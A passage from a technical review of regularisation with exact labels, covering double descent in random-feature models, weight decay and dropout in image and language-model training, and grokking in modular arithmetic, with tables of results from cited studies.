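| 100 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

When there are as many features as training examples and no regularisation penalty, the predicted error is infinite even with exact labels. Label noise makes this peak larger but does not cause it.

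The rows below the threshold show what causes the peak. With N features and n examples, the test error there is the out-of-reach share multiplied by n/(n − N), as in the example with omitted features. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 features per example halves the out-of-reach share but raises the multiplier from 2 to 10. Once the random features are drawn, the out-of-reach part is a fixed function of the input, but to the student it is indistinguishable from noise. As with label noise in linear regression, fitting it requires very large weights near the threshold but only small weights when features far outnumber examples.

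A target can also contain a part that stays out of reach however many features there are. When the number of examples is only a fixed multiple of the input dimension, random features can learn just the linear part of a function. Mei and Montanari compared three targets, using 300 examples with 100 inputs each:

- x₁ plus random noise of variance 0.5;
- x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2, with exact labels;
- x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, with exact labels.

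The non-linear terms in the second and third targets also have a variance of 0.5. The theory gives all three the same error on fresh labels at every width, and the simulated errors were very close.

### More features never hurt if the penalty is right

The column for the best penalty has no peak. Simon and colleagues proved that this holds for random-feature regression in general. If the ridge penalty takes its best value at each size, adding random features or examples never raises the test error, and it lowers the error as long as the features carry any information about the target. The theorem holds for any target and any level of label noise. Like their result on the best penalty, it is about an error formula that treats the features as Gaussian. That formula closely matched experiments with 256 CIFAR-10 images and random ReLU features.

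A random-features model performs kernel regression with a slightly wrong kernel. It computes the similarity of two inputs by multiplying each hidden unit's responses to them and averaging the products over all units. With few units, this average depends heavily on which units the model drew. Its random error shrinks like 1/√N with N units, so adding features brings the model closer to kernel regression with one fixed kernel.

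The theorem requires the penalty to be tuned. Without a penalty, going from 0.5 to 0.9 features per example raises the error from 0.62 to 1.63. Tuning matters less as the model grows. At 10 features per example, the best penalty in the table is zero, and Mei and Montanari proved that, above the threshold, the error without a penalty falls steadily with width. The theorem also doesn't cover irrelevant inputs, because the added features must be further random draws of the same kind.

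### Where the gains stop

The limiting kernel has its own error, about 0.028 in the table, which adding width cannot remove. Going from 2 to 10 features per example cuts the error from 0.17 to 0.04, but going from 10 to 100 removes only another 0.015.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* that this levelling off occurs across a broad class of high-dimensional problems. Once the features far outnumber the examples, the model has essentially the same error as the kernel, and adding more features makes no significant difference. The error is set by the number of features or the number of examples, whichever is smaller, so having too few features raises it about as much as having too few examples.

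In one of their simulations, each input had 50 dimensions and the labels were exact values of a fourth-degree polynomial. The linear and quadratic parts of the polynomial each accounted for 40% of the variance, and the cubic and quartic parts for 10% each. According to their theory, a model trained on well over 50² = 2,500 examples but well under 50³ = 125,000 learns only the linear and quadratic parts. Its error is therefore about 20% of the variance, whether it has ten or a thousand times as many features as examples. Only more data or a better kernel would reduce that error. The simulation also showed a large peak in error where the number of features was about equal to the number of examples.

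### A ridge penalty inside the activation function

Very wide random-feature models can work without an explicit penalty partly because their activation function has a similar effect. If a unit's input is roughly Gaussian with variance 1, the output of a ReLU is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: a constant of about 0.40, a linear part with variance 0.25, and a remainder with variance 0.091. The linear part lets the model learn a linear target. In a wide model, the remainder adds 0.091 to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere, so it acts as a ridge penalty, like the noisy measurements in the earlier example from Hastie and colleagues.

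The strength of this penalty is 0.091 divided by 0.25, or 0.36. According to the formula for the best ridge penalty, that strength is ideal when the noise variance is 36% of the variance of the linear signal. In Mei and Montanari's model, an extra penalty helps a very wide ReLU model only if the noise is above that level.

For this purpose, "noise" includes any part of the target that the model cannot learn. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's earlier example, where exact labels gave the sign of a linear function, that part was 57% as large as the linear part. A wide ReLU model would therefore have a lower squared error in that example with some extra penalty. For an exactly linear target, the built-in penalty is already too strong.

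### Two descents as the penalty shrinks

Double descent can also occur when the model stays the same and only the penalty changes. Take a linear student with 100 exact examples and 90 features, of which 80 have variance 1 and 10 have a variance of one millionth. Let each group account for half of the label's variance. The error formula from Simon and colleagues' work on the best penalty then gives:

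| Ridge penalty | Test error |
|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.0001 | 2.48 |
| Approaching zero | 0 |

At a penalty of 0.8, the student learns part of what the strong features contribute to the label. At 0.0001, it learns almost all of their contribution but barely uses the weak features, so the half of the label that depends on the weak features acts as noise. With 80 strong features and only 100 examples, the student fits much of that noise. As the penalty approaches zero, it learns the weak features too and recovers the function exactly.

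Someone who lowered a large penalty until the error began to rise would stop near 0.8 and miss the perfect solution. A penalty of zero is therefore worth testing directly when labels are exact. The example is extreme, because the weak features need enormous weights to matter. Mei and Montanari proved that very wide random-feature models have no such second minimum in their setting, where the inputs have no weak directions. Ordinary networks learn some directions far more slowly than others, so varying their weight decay could produce a similar curve, but the linear example does not show that it does.

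### Image networks with clean labels

In ordinary networks the hidden units change during training, so these formulas do not apply directly. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) ran the main experiments in *Deep Double Descent*. They varied the width k of two kinds of image network, a ResNet18 and a plain five-layer convolutional network. The four stages of each had k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and k = 64 gives the standard ResNet18.

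On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, both the five-layer networks and the ResNets had a peak in test error without any added label noise. The five-layer networks trained for 500,000 steps without data augmentation, and the ResNets trained for 4,000 passes through the data with it. On CIFAR-10, the ResNets' test error levelled off around the threshold and peaked only when the researchers corrupted some of the labels.

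Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, removed augmentation, which is itself a kind of regulariser, along with weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs). They trained convolutional networks with base widths from 1 to 64 for 4,000 passes, and double descent still appeared on CIFAR-100 with its standard labels. Near the threshold, small changes to a training image changed the loss sharply, while wider networks were much smoother around their training images. This smoothness is harmful when an image is mislabelled, because a wide network then predicts the wrong class for slightly altered versions of that image as well, a problem that exact labels avoid.

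Easier tasks show little or no peak in test error. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that the test error of two-layer networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits fell steadily with width when the labels were unaltered, but formed a distinct peak when 10% or 20% of them were wrong. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), which covers widths from 2 to 10,000 hidden units on MNIST, test error also kept falling after training error had become negligible.

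Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, gives figures for networks with four fully connected layers, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits without weight decay or dropout.

| Units per layer | Weights | Training accuracy | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,514 | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| 16 | 13,274 | 99.9% | 6.6% |
| 32 | 27,562 | 100% | 4.6% |
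| 128 | 134,794 | 100% | 3.3% |
| 512 | 932,362 | 100% | 3.1% |
| 1,024 | 2,913,290 | 100% | 3.2% |

Error does not peak at any of these widths, although there could be a narrow peak between two of them. Beyond the point of a perfect fit, the first fivefold increase in weights reduced error by 1.3 percentage points, but a further increase of more than twentyfold reduced it by only about 0.1.

Johannsen also reports a peak for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but the evidence for it is poor. The network at the supposed peak classified only 46% of its training images correctly, and its test accuracy varied by 17.5 percentage points between runs. Among the networks that did fit the training set, test error fell from 34.2% with 814,000 weights to 28.0% with 4.15 million. Elsewhere, the paper reports an error of about 15% for networks of the smaller size and does not explain the difference,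 so I would not rely on these absolute error rates.

On CIFAR-10 with unaltered labels, *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports a peak for five-layer convolutional networks, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNets had only a plateau.

Gamba and colleagues attribute the peak on CIFAR-100 to the complexity of the dataset, which has only 500 training images per class. That agrees with the theory, since a network can't capture as much of a harder target. But people labelled CIFAR-100, and with 100 classes, the labels may also include more mistakes or ambiguous cases. Separating the two explanations would require a similarly difficult task with labels computed by a program.

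### Choosing a size

Counting weights does not reliably locate the threshold. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) places it, for squared error, near the number of examples multiplied by the number of outputs, and notes that redundant data or weights can move it. For Johannsen's digits that would be 100,000 weights, yet networks with 27,562 classified every training image correctly, which is easier than matching ten target numbers exactly. Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. That number also depends on how long training lasts and whether it uses augmentation.

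Training error is therefore worth monitoring. A network that can barely fit its exact labels may be at its worst size, and either widening it or adding a tuned penalty can help. In the random-feature table, the best penalty cuts the test error at 1.1 features per example from 1.48 to 0.24, while going to 10 features per example without a penalty cuts it to 0.04. If the network already fits its labels easily, more width will probably help a little and is unlikely to do harm, but large improvements have to come from more data or a better-suited architecture.

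Adding training data can move a model back to the threshold. If a random-feature model has two features per example and the number of examples doubles, it ends up exactly at the threshold, and without a penalty its error rises sharply. Nakkiran and colleagues saw something similar in translation, where some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Those labels were not exact, because a sentence has many correct translations, but the random-feature calculation shows the same risk for exact labels. An unregularised model close to the threshold should therefore gain parameters as its dataset grows.

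## Image and language models with regularisers switched off

Training the same network with and without a regulariser is the most direct way to find out what it contributes. Zhang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the original, human-assigned labels, alongside their random-label experiment.

### Removing regularisers from image networks

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay and random cropping, a form of data augmentation that crops each image slightly differently each time it is used. The table gives test accuracy.

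| Network | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 89.31% | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 81.22% | 79.66% | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00% | 82.00% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | – | – | 53.35% | 52.39% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | – | – | 50.39% | 50.51% |

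All of these networks fitted at least 99.8% of their training labels, so weight decay could only affect which near-perfect fit training reached. It changed test accuracy by −0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. With 10,000 test images, chance can change accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points, so weight decay had no clear effect on the standard small Inception network. Cropping added 3 to 4 points. Architecture mattered far more than either, since the unregularised Inception network was 33 points more accurate than the better of the two fully connected networks.

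Regularisers made a much larger difference on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues trained a full-sized Inception network. The last column gives the highest test accuracy at any point in training, where they reported it.

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.18% | 77.84% | – |
| yes | no | no | 92.33% | 72.95% | – |
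| no | no | yes | 90.60% | 67.18% | 72.57% |
| no | no | no | 99.53% | 59.80% | 63.16% |

Removing all the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 3.3 for the small Inception network on CIFAR-10. With augmentation on, removing dropout and weight decay together lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and removing augmentation as well lowered it by another 13.2. Without augmentation, weight decay alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points. The network with no regularisers still classified 59.8% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes.

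Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?*, asked whether enough data augmentation makes weight decay and dropout unnecessary. They trained an all-convolutional network and a much larger wide residual network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both weight decay and dropout or with neither. They trained each version without augmentation, with light augmentation (flips and small shifts), and with heavier augmentation that also rotated, stretched and sheared the images and changed their contrast and brightness.

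Weight decay and dropout improved the wide residual network by only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100. With heavier augmentation on CIFAR-100, the network did slightly better without them. The all-convolutional network sometimes did clearly better without weight decay and dropout, for example on CIFAR-100, where nobody had tuned their strength.

The comparison put the unregularised networks at a disadvantage because it used learning rates that earlier work had tuned for regularised training. But the ImageNet runs lasted only 20 or 25 passes through the data, which left less time to overfit. This may partly explain why Hernández-García and König found so little benefit from weight decay and dropout, while Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network lost 4.9 points without them.

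### Why augmentation helps even when labels are right

Zhang and colleagues count augmentation as an explicit regulariser. Hernández-García and König classify it separately because it does not reduce the network's capacity and the altered images can show plausible variations of real objects. The distinction is useful when labels are exact, because augmentation can add information about the target function that the original labels do not contain. Training on flipped copies of cat pictures, for example, adds the fact that a mirror image of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

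The classical bound for perfect fits to exact labels shows how much knowing that shifted images share a label can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose that the possible inputs come in groups of 25, such as the 25 positions of a 28-by-28 window in a 32-by-32 image, and that each group shares one label. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign two classes to N inputs, but only 2^(N/25) of them give each group a single label. Restricting the learner to those functions divides log |H| by 25, so the same guarantee needs only about a twenty-fifth as many examples. Augmentation helps less than this in practice, because it makes the network more likely to treat the versions alike but doesn't guarantee it, and a convolutional network partly does so already.

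The same reasoning applies when a program computes the labels. If a network is learning to add two numbers, swapping the numbers in a training example gives another example with the same correct label. The change must preserve the label, though. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so an augmentation that did this would add wrong labels to a clean dataset.

### What dropout costs

At each training step, dropout with rate p sets each unit's output to zero with probability p. The usual version divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p, which keeps each unit's average output the same, and leaves every unit on after training.

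In a linear model with features xᵢ and weights wᵢ, the average effect is easy to calculate. Dropout adds the following term to the squared error on each example:

p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

In linear regression, dropout acts as a ridge penalty that is stronger for features with large values, and this penalty remains even when the labels are exact or the data unlimited. If the label is 2x and x has a mean square of 1, the best weight under dropout is 2(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. A rate of 0.5 therefore halves every prediction, whereas fitting the data exactly would give the correct weight of 2.

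Spare units reduce this error. If 100 units all carry the same feature, the penalty is smallest when they share the weight equally, and with a dropout rate of 0.5 the prediction is only about 1% too small. This sharing prevents units from adapting too closely to one another, because no prediction can rely on a single unit. Like other penalties, it can also help to select a better fit when the data leave several possible, but it uses up capacity on duplicate units.

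Both of these image studies removed dropout and weight decay together, so neither isolates the effect of dropout. The language models described below provide better evidence.

### Early stopping on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues saw no potential benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet without augmentation, the network's highest accuracy during training was 3.4 percentage points above its final accuracy when trained without weight decay, and 5.4 points above it when trained with weight decay. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping because Zhang and colleagues used the test images to find the peak.

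Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, found the same contrast with residual networks. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes fitted its training set without harming its test performance. When a ResNet101 was trained on ImageNet for 160 passes instead of the usual 90, its test loss rose as it fitted more of the training set. The training settings they list include weight decay, so these runs show the effect of longer training with that regulariser still on.

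Their explanation combines label noise with a limited number of weights. Some ImageNet labels are wrong, and some images show several objects but have only one label. ImageNet has about a million training images and ResNets have about ten million weights, so the networks are overparameterised, but not hugely.

Wen and colleagues support this with a theorem about linear classifiers. Each input is a fixed signal vector, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its class, plus Gaussian noise in every dimension. The number of dimensions is a fixed multiple of the number of examples n, and gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier. With high probability over the training set:

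- If the labels are exact, the test error of this classifier is at most of order n^(−c) for some positive constant c.
- If a fixed share of the training labels are flipped, its test error stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.
- With the same flipped labels, stopping at a suitable time brings the error back to order n^(−c), with a different constant.

To fit a flipped label, the classifier has to rely on the random part of that input enough to outweigh the signal. This barely affects other inputs when there are far more dimensions than examples, as in the earlier account of benign overfitting, but when there are only a few times as many, the errors on other inputs do not vanish. Fitting exact labels never requires the classifier to outweigh the signal. The clean-label result is less impressive than it looks, because the theorem assumes the signal gets stronger as n grows,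 which makes the clean problem very easy.

In one set of control experiments, Wen and colleagues randomly changed 10% to 40% of CIFAR-10's labels, and validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply. In another, they removed suspicious examples late in training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed, they dropped images whose label disagreed with the network's prediction, and on ImageNet, those whose label was not among the network's five most likely classes. In both cases, validation accuracy kept improving instead of falling.

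The CIFAR-10 controls show that wrong labels can cause this kind of overfitting, although Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found large, deep networks that did best after fitting all their random labels. The ImageNet control is weaker evidence because it also removes difficult images with correct labels. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so too little information per class could explain some of the overfitting. A test with computed labels and a similarly large number of classes would separate the two explanations.

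### What else changes when weight decay is removed

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs. Doubling all the weights in that layer therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so weight decay cannot simplify the function by shrinking them. Weight decay does change how fast the layer learns.

The loss depends only on the direction of the layer's weight vector, not its length, so the gradient is always perpendicular to that vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, every gradient step then makes the vector longer, and a longer vector turns through a smaller angle at each step. Without weight decay, the layer therefore learns more and more slowly, as it would if the learning rate were being lowered.

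Weight decay shortens the weight vector at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate η times the decay strength λ. The vector's length settles when this shrinkage balances the growth from gradient updates, and the vector then turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and no momentum, that is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Removing weight decay without adjusting the learning rate therefore changes how far the vector turns per step as well as removing the regulariser. This agrees with Hernández-García and König's observation that networks without regularisers or augmentation did better with a higher learning rate.

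*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) reports a similar effect in language models. Matching the effective learning rate could replace weight decay, but only when the weights were stored as 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, the lower-precision format that is standard for training language models, the matched runs diverged midway. Training in bfloat16 with weight decay and a higher learning rate was stable and reached a lower training loss. Preventing overfitting cannot explain a lower training loss, so weight decay was improving the optimisation itself.

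Rounding is one plausible reason. A bfloat16 number has 7 binary digits for its fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format. For a weight just above 1, any update smaller than about 0.004 is lost, while for a weight of 0.1 the threshold is about 0.00025. Keeping the weights small therefore preserves more of the small updates.

Weight decay also affects the curvature of the training loss. In ordinary gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then oscillates around it. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that weight decay slowed this rise. In convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations. In a fully connected network with a limit of 100, a weight decay of 0.02 made the curvature settle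 at about 80, whereas a simple correction for the penalty would have predicted 99.98.

Saether and colleagues report that weight decay strong enough to lower the curvature in this way did not harm test loss. Weight decay can have these effects on optimisation even when the labels are exact, so exact labels alone are not a reason to set it to zero. If a network does worse without it, the cause may be a poor learning rate or unstable training, and changing the training settings might fix the problem.

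### The next word is not an exact label

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The text is the input and the token that followed is the label. After "She opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or many others. The label correctly records what someone wrote, but the input does not determine it, so the label is noisy in the sense used here.

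Formulas for the loss of language models include this noise as a constant. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, start from the standard one,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. The loss is the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token), and E is the part that remains however large the model and the dataset become.

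*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) fits loss curves whose limits for unlimited data are between 1.89 and 1.96. These rough extrapolations imply that even an ideal model would typically give the actual next token a probability of only about 15%. If the input fully determined the target, the limit would be zero.

Experiments on language models are therefore evidence about very noisy labels. They are still useful here because they can show what happens when labels are noisy but the model has little opportunity to memorise the noise. Large models often train on each piece of text only once. Their loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is then a loss on unseen text, which they cannot reduce by memorising that batch.

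### Dropout in a single pass

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested dropout in this setting. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, on a 10-billion-token sample of web text, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained two Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. For these, they mainly compared no dropout with a rate of 0.3.

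All the models had a lower loss on held-out text when trained without dropout. The Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and after further training, BERT was better at answering questions about a passage. Leaving out dropout improved BERT only marginally on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training gave worse results than not using it at all. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 worsened results less than a rate of 0.3.

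This is what the linear calculation suggests. Dropout makes the training data harder to fit, and a single pass over the data causes almost no overfitting for it to prevent. Practice has also moved away from dropout. According to Liu and colleagues, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1, while reports on newer open models such as LLaMA do not mention dropout.

Strong weight decay does similar harm. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to a billion weights and compared the usual weight decay of 0.1 with a value of 1.0. When the models saw each token once, the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every amount of compute. So even very noisy labels do not make more regularisation useful if the model sees each label only once.

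### Weight decay when text repeats

The result reverses when a model passes over the same text many times. Lovelace and colleagues describe the damage by adding a term to the loss formula. Its simplest form is

P × (number of extra passes) × (weights per unique token),

where P is a fitted constant. For a model with a billion weights that makes six passes over 250 million tokens, the term is 5 × 4 × P = 20P. In a single pass it is zero. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

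The next table lists results from studies of training on repeated text. Losses are comparable only between rows from the same study and data. The first row comes from *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Lovelace and colleagues reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the table gives its natural logarithm.

| Study | Unique tokens | Loss with weight decay 0.1 | Loss with stronger weight decay |
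|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 100 million | 3.88 (257 million weights) | 3.42 (257 million weights) |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 3.75 (best size tested) | 3.43 (extrapolated to unlimited size) |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 250 million | 3.14 (3 billion weights) | 3.01 (1 billion weights) |
| Lovelace and colleagues, smaller budget | 500 million | 2.92 (700 million weights) | 2.93 (830 million weights) |
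| Lovelace and colleagues, larger budget | 500 million | 2.90 (5 billion weights) | 2.81 (2.5 billion weights) |

In the rows from Lovelace and colleagues, both settings had the same computing budget, and each used the model size and number of passes that the fitted formula gave for that setting. With 500 million tokens, the two settings did about equally well at the smaller budget, and strong weight decay did better at three times that budget.

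Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights to 3.2 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. At the usual value of 0.1, the largest model did worse than the 600-million-weight model. With tuned weight decay, loss fell steadily as models grew. This resembles Simon and colleagues' theorem that more features never hurt when the penalty is right.

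Averaging several independently trained models lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 with unlimited numbers of very large models. The averaged models generally worked best with half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as a single model. A likely reason is that models make partly different errors when they overfit, so averaging cancels some of the errors that weight decay would otherwise have to prevent.

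Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that the need for stronger weight decay also depends on the batch size, the number of text sequences in each training step. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained repeatedly on a billion tokens, reached a best loss of 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences and 2.977 with batches of 64, after separate tuning for each. Tuning the weight decay was important with the larger batches, but with the smaller ones the value that was best after one pass, 0.3, was still best after 20.

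Min's explanation is that the random differences between small batches act as a regulariser. Varying the order of the data had a similar effect, since repeating the same batches in every pass raised the loss from 2.977 to 3.011 with small batches and from 3.124 to 3.205 with large ones. Reducing the batch size from 64 to 16 lowered the training loss but raised the validation loss, so more randomness did not always mean less overfitting.

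Corrupting the input can also help when text repeats. Xu and colleagues added a second training loss on copies of the text with randomly hidden tokens. For a model with 1.4 billion weights and 100 million unique tokens, this reduced the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, even though they had already tuned the weight decay. They estimated that when 200 to 400 million tokens were available, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Dropout, which also hides information at random, did harm when training made a single pass over the text.

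These studies of repeated text compare weak with strong weight decay, and even the baseline that Kim and colleagues call unregularised had a weight decay of 0.1. The results also depend on next tokens that the context does not determine, which a model can memorise when it sees them repeatedly. A fixed set of exact labels has no such randomness, so the benefit of strong weight decay may not extend to it. The single-pass results are easier to apply, because a program that computes exact labels can often produce new examples with little computation. A network that trains on each example only once has little to gain from dropout.

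## Why weight decay can matter with exact labels in modular arithmetic

In modular addition, counting returns to zero on reaching a fixed number p, much like the hours on a clock. With p = 97, adding 50 and 60 gives 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. There are 97² = 9,409 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 96. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. A program computes the labels, so they are all exact.

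The network usually receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6. It can memorise the training pairs like a look-up table and give arbitrary answers everywhere else. There are 97^9,409 possible tables, so with 1,882 training pairs the classical bound on the error rate, for perfect fits to exact labels, is about 23. This is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For a learner restricted to rules of the form ra + sb + t modulo 97, the same bound would be just under 1%, so the training pairs contain plenty of information for a learner that favours the right kind of rule.

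In many experiments, the network learned to add in the time available only when it was trained with weight decay. The labels had no noise to suppress, so weight decay must have helped in some other way.

### Good predictions that arrive late

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic tasks. Training accuracy reached nearly 100% early on, while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near chance. Much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands of steps, held-out accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%, which they called grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) write in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that Power's networks could generalise without regularisation if the training set was large enough, but that regularisation became crucial as the training set shrank.

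Manir and Rupa (2026) reproduced the effect modulo 97 in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, using 20% of the pairs for training. A fully connected network with two layers of 256 units fitted all 1,882 training pairs by step 1,000 but did not reach 99% test accuracy until step 33,000.

In between, its test accuracy was about 20%, well above the 1% that guessing would give, though Manir and Rupa describe it as near chance. This is probably because the network adds its representations of the two numbers, so it must give the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). About 20% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and a network that had only memorised the training set would get those right.

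### Too little and too much weight decay

Manir and Rupa then varied the weight decay of a network with four layers of 512 units. They trained three copies at each strength, for up to 400,000 steps. The delay in the table is the number of steps between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 99% test accuracy.

| Weight decay | Networks that generalised | Average delay | Delay × weight decay |
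|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The last column is nearly constant, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. At a weight decay of 0.00001, the same pattern would give a delay of about two million steps, five times as long as the runs lasted. The networks may therefore have needed more time, although Manir and Rupa conclude that too little weight decay prevents generalisation. They did not test a weight decay of zero.

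Too much weight decay causes a different failure. At 0.002 and above, none of the networks reached 99% accuracy even on their training pairs within 60,000 steps. The limit depends on the rest of the set-up, since the two-layer network that generalised at step 33,000 also used a weight decay of 0.002, but with a lower learning rate.

The same sweep on a one-layer Transformer supports only half of the conclusion. No copy generalised at a weight decay of 0.01, but all of them did at every strength tested from 0.1 to 5.0, the highest value in the sweep. The average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5 and showed no steady trend at higher strengths.

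Manir and Rupa call weight decay the dominant control in their experiments, and their results support this. Changing the weight decay changed the fully connected network's delay by a factor of 15. Changing the activation function from GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) to ReLU lengthened the delay about fourfold, and the Transformer took 1.9 times as long as the fully connected network when each had its best weight decay.

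### The error that weight decay leaves behind

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains why the delay depends on weight decay in this way. The theory covers networks trained on squared error in which multiplying every weight by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. For example, doubling every weight in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases multiplies the output by four.

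Over a short stretch of training, a network behaves almost like a linear model. The kernel of that linear model, called the neural tangent kernel, determines how quickly gradient descent can fit each pattern in the labels. Let Λ be the kernel's strength for one pattern, y the amount of that pattern in the labels and f the amount in the network's output. Gradient descent pushes f towards y at the rate Λ(y − f). Weight decay shrinks f at the rate 2μf, where μ is the weight decay λ, rescaled to match the way the loss averages over examples. The two effects balance when

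f = Λy/(Λ + 2μ).

This is the same shrinkage as in ridge regression. In a run described below, 2μ was about 1, so with a fixed kernel the network would miss 1% of a pattern of strength 100 and half of a pattern of strength 1. It can still classify every training pair correctly, because the right answer only needs to have the largest output.

In ridge regression with exact labels and a signal spread evenly over the features, this shortfall is a pure cost. In a network, the remaining error also keeps changing the features, and Λ changes with them. Pracher and colleagues approximate this as

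rate of change of Λ = a(y − f) − 2μΛ,

where a is positive if correcting the output also strengthens the features that produced the correction. Inserting the balanced value of f gives

rate of change of Λ = 2μ × (ay/(Λ + 2μ) − Λ).

Λ decays to zero for a pattern that is absent from the labels (y = 0) and settles at a positive value for one that is present. For example, with a = 1, y = 1 and μ = 0.15, a pattern that starts at Λ = 0.25 ends at 0.86, and the network goes from reproducing 45% of it to 74%.

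The leading factor 2μ sets the speed of the whole process, so when weight decay is weak, the number of training steps needed is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. This matches the pattern in Manir and Rupa's table. Test accuracy can jump even though the features improve gradually, because a held-out answer becomes correct only when the right output exceeds the largest wrong one, and this may happen for many answers at about the same time.

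For modular addition, the useful patterns are waves. A network can place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number, and do the same for b. Adding the angles lets it score each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which equals 1 for the right answer. With p = 97 and a single value of k, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so trained networks combine several values. No wrong answer scores well on all of them. In a network trained modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues saw wave patterns in the kernel grow clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000, much of it after training accuracy had levelled off.

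Without weight decay, the remaining error in this model shrinks to zero and the features stop changing. But features also change while the network is still fitting its labels, so this does not rule out unregularised networks learning the right features. The theory also follows one pattern at a time and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant.

### A grid of 7,560 networks

Pracher and colleagues tested the theory modulo 23, where there are 529 pairs. They trained networks with 256 hidden units on 368 of the pairs for 24,000 updates each, using 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. They counted a network as fitting or generalising if its accuracy was above 90%. The table shows one run for each of the four outcomes.

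| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay | 1/(ηλ), in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
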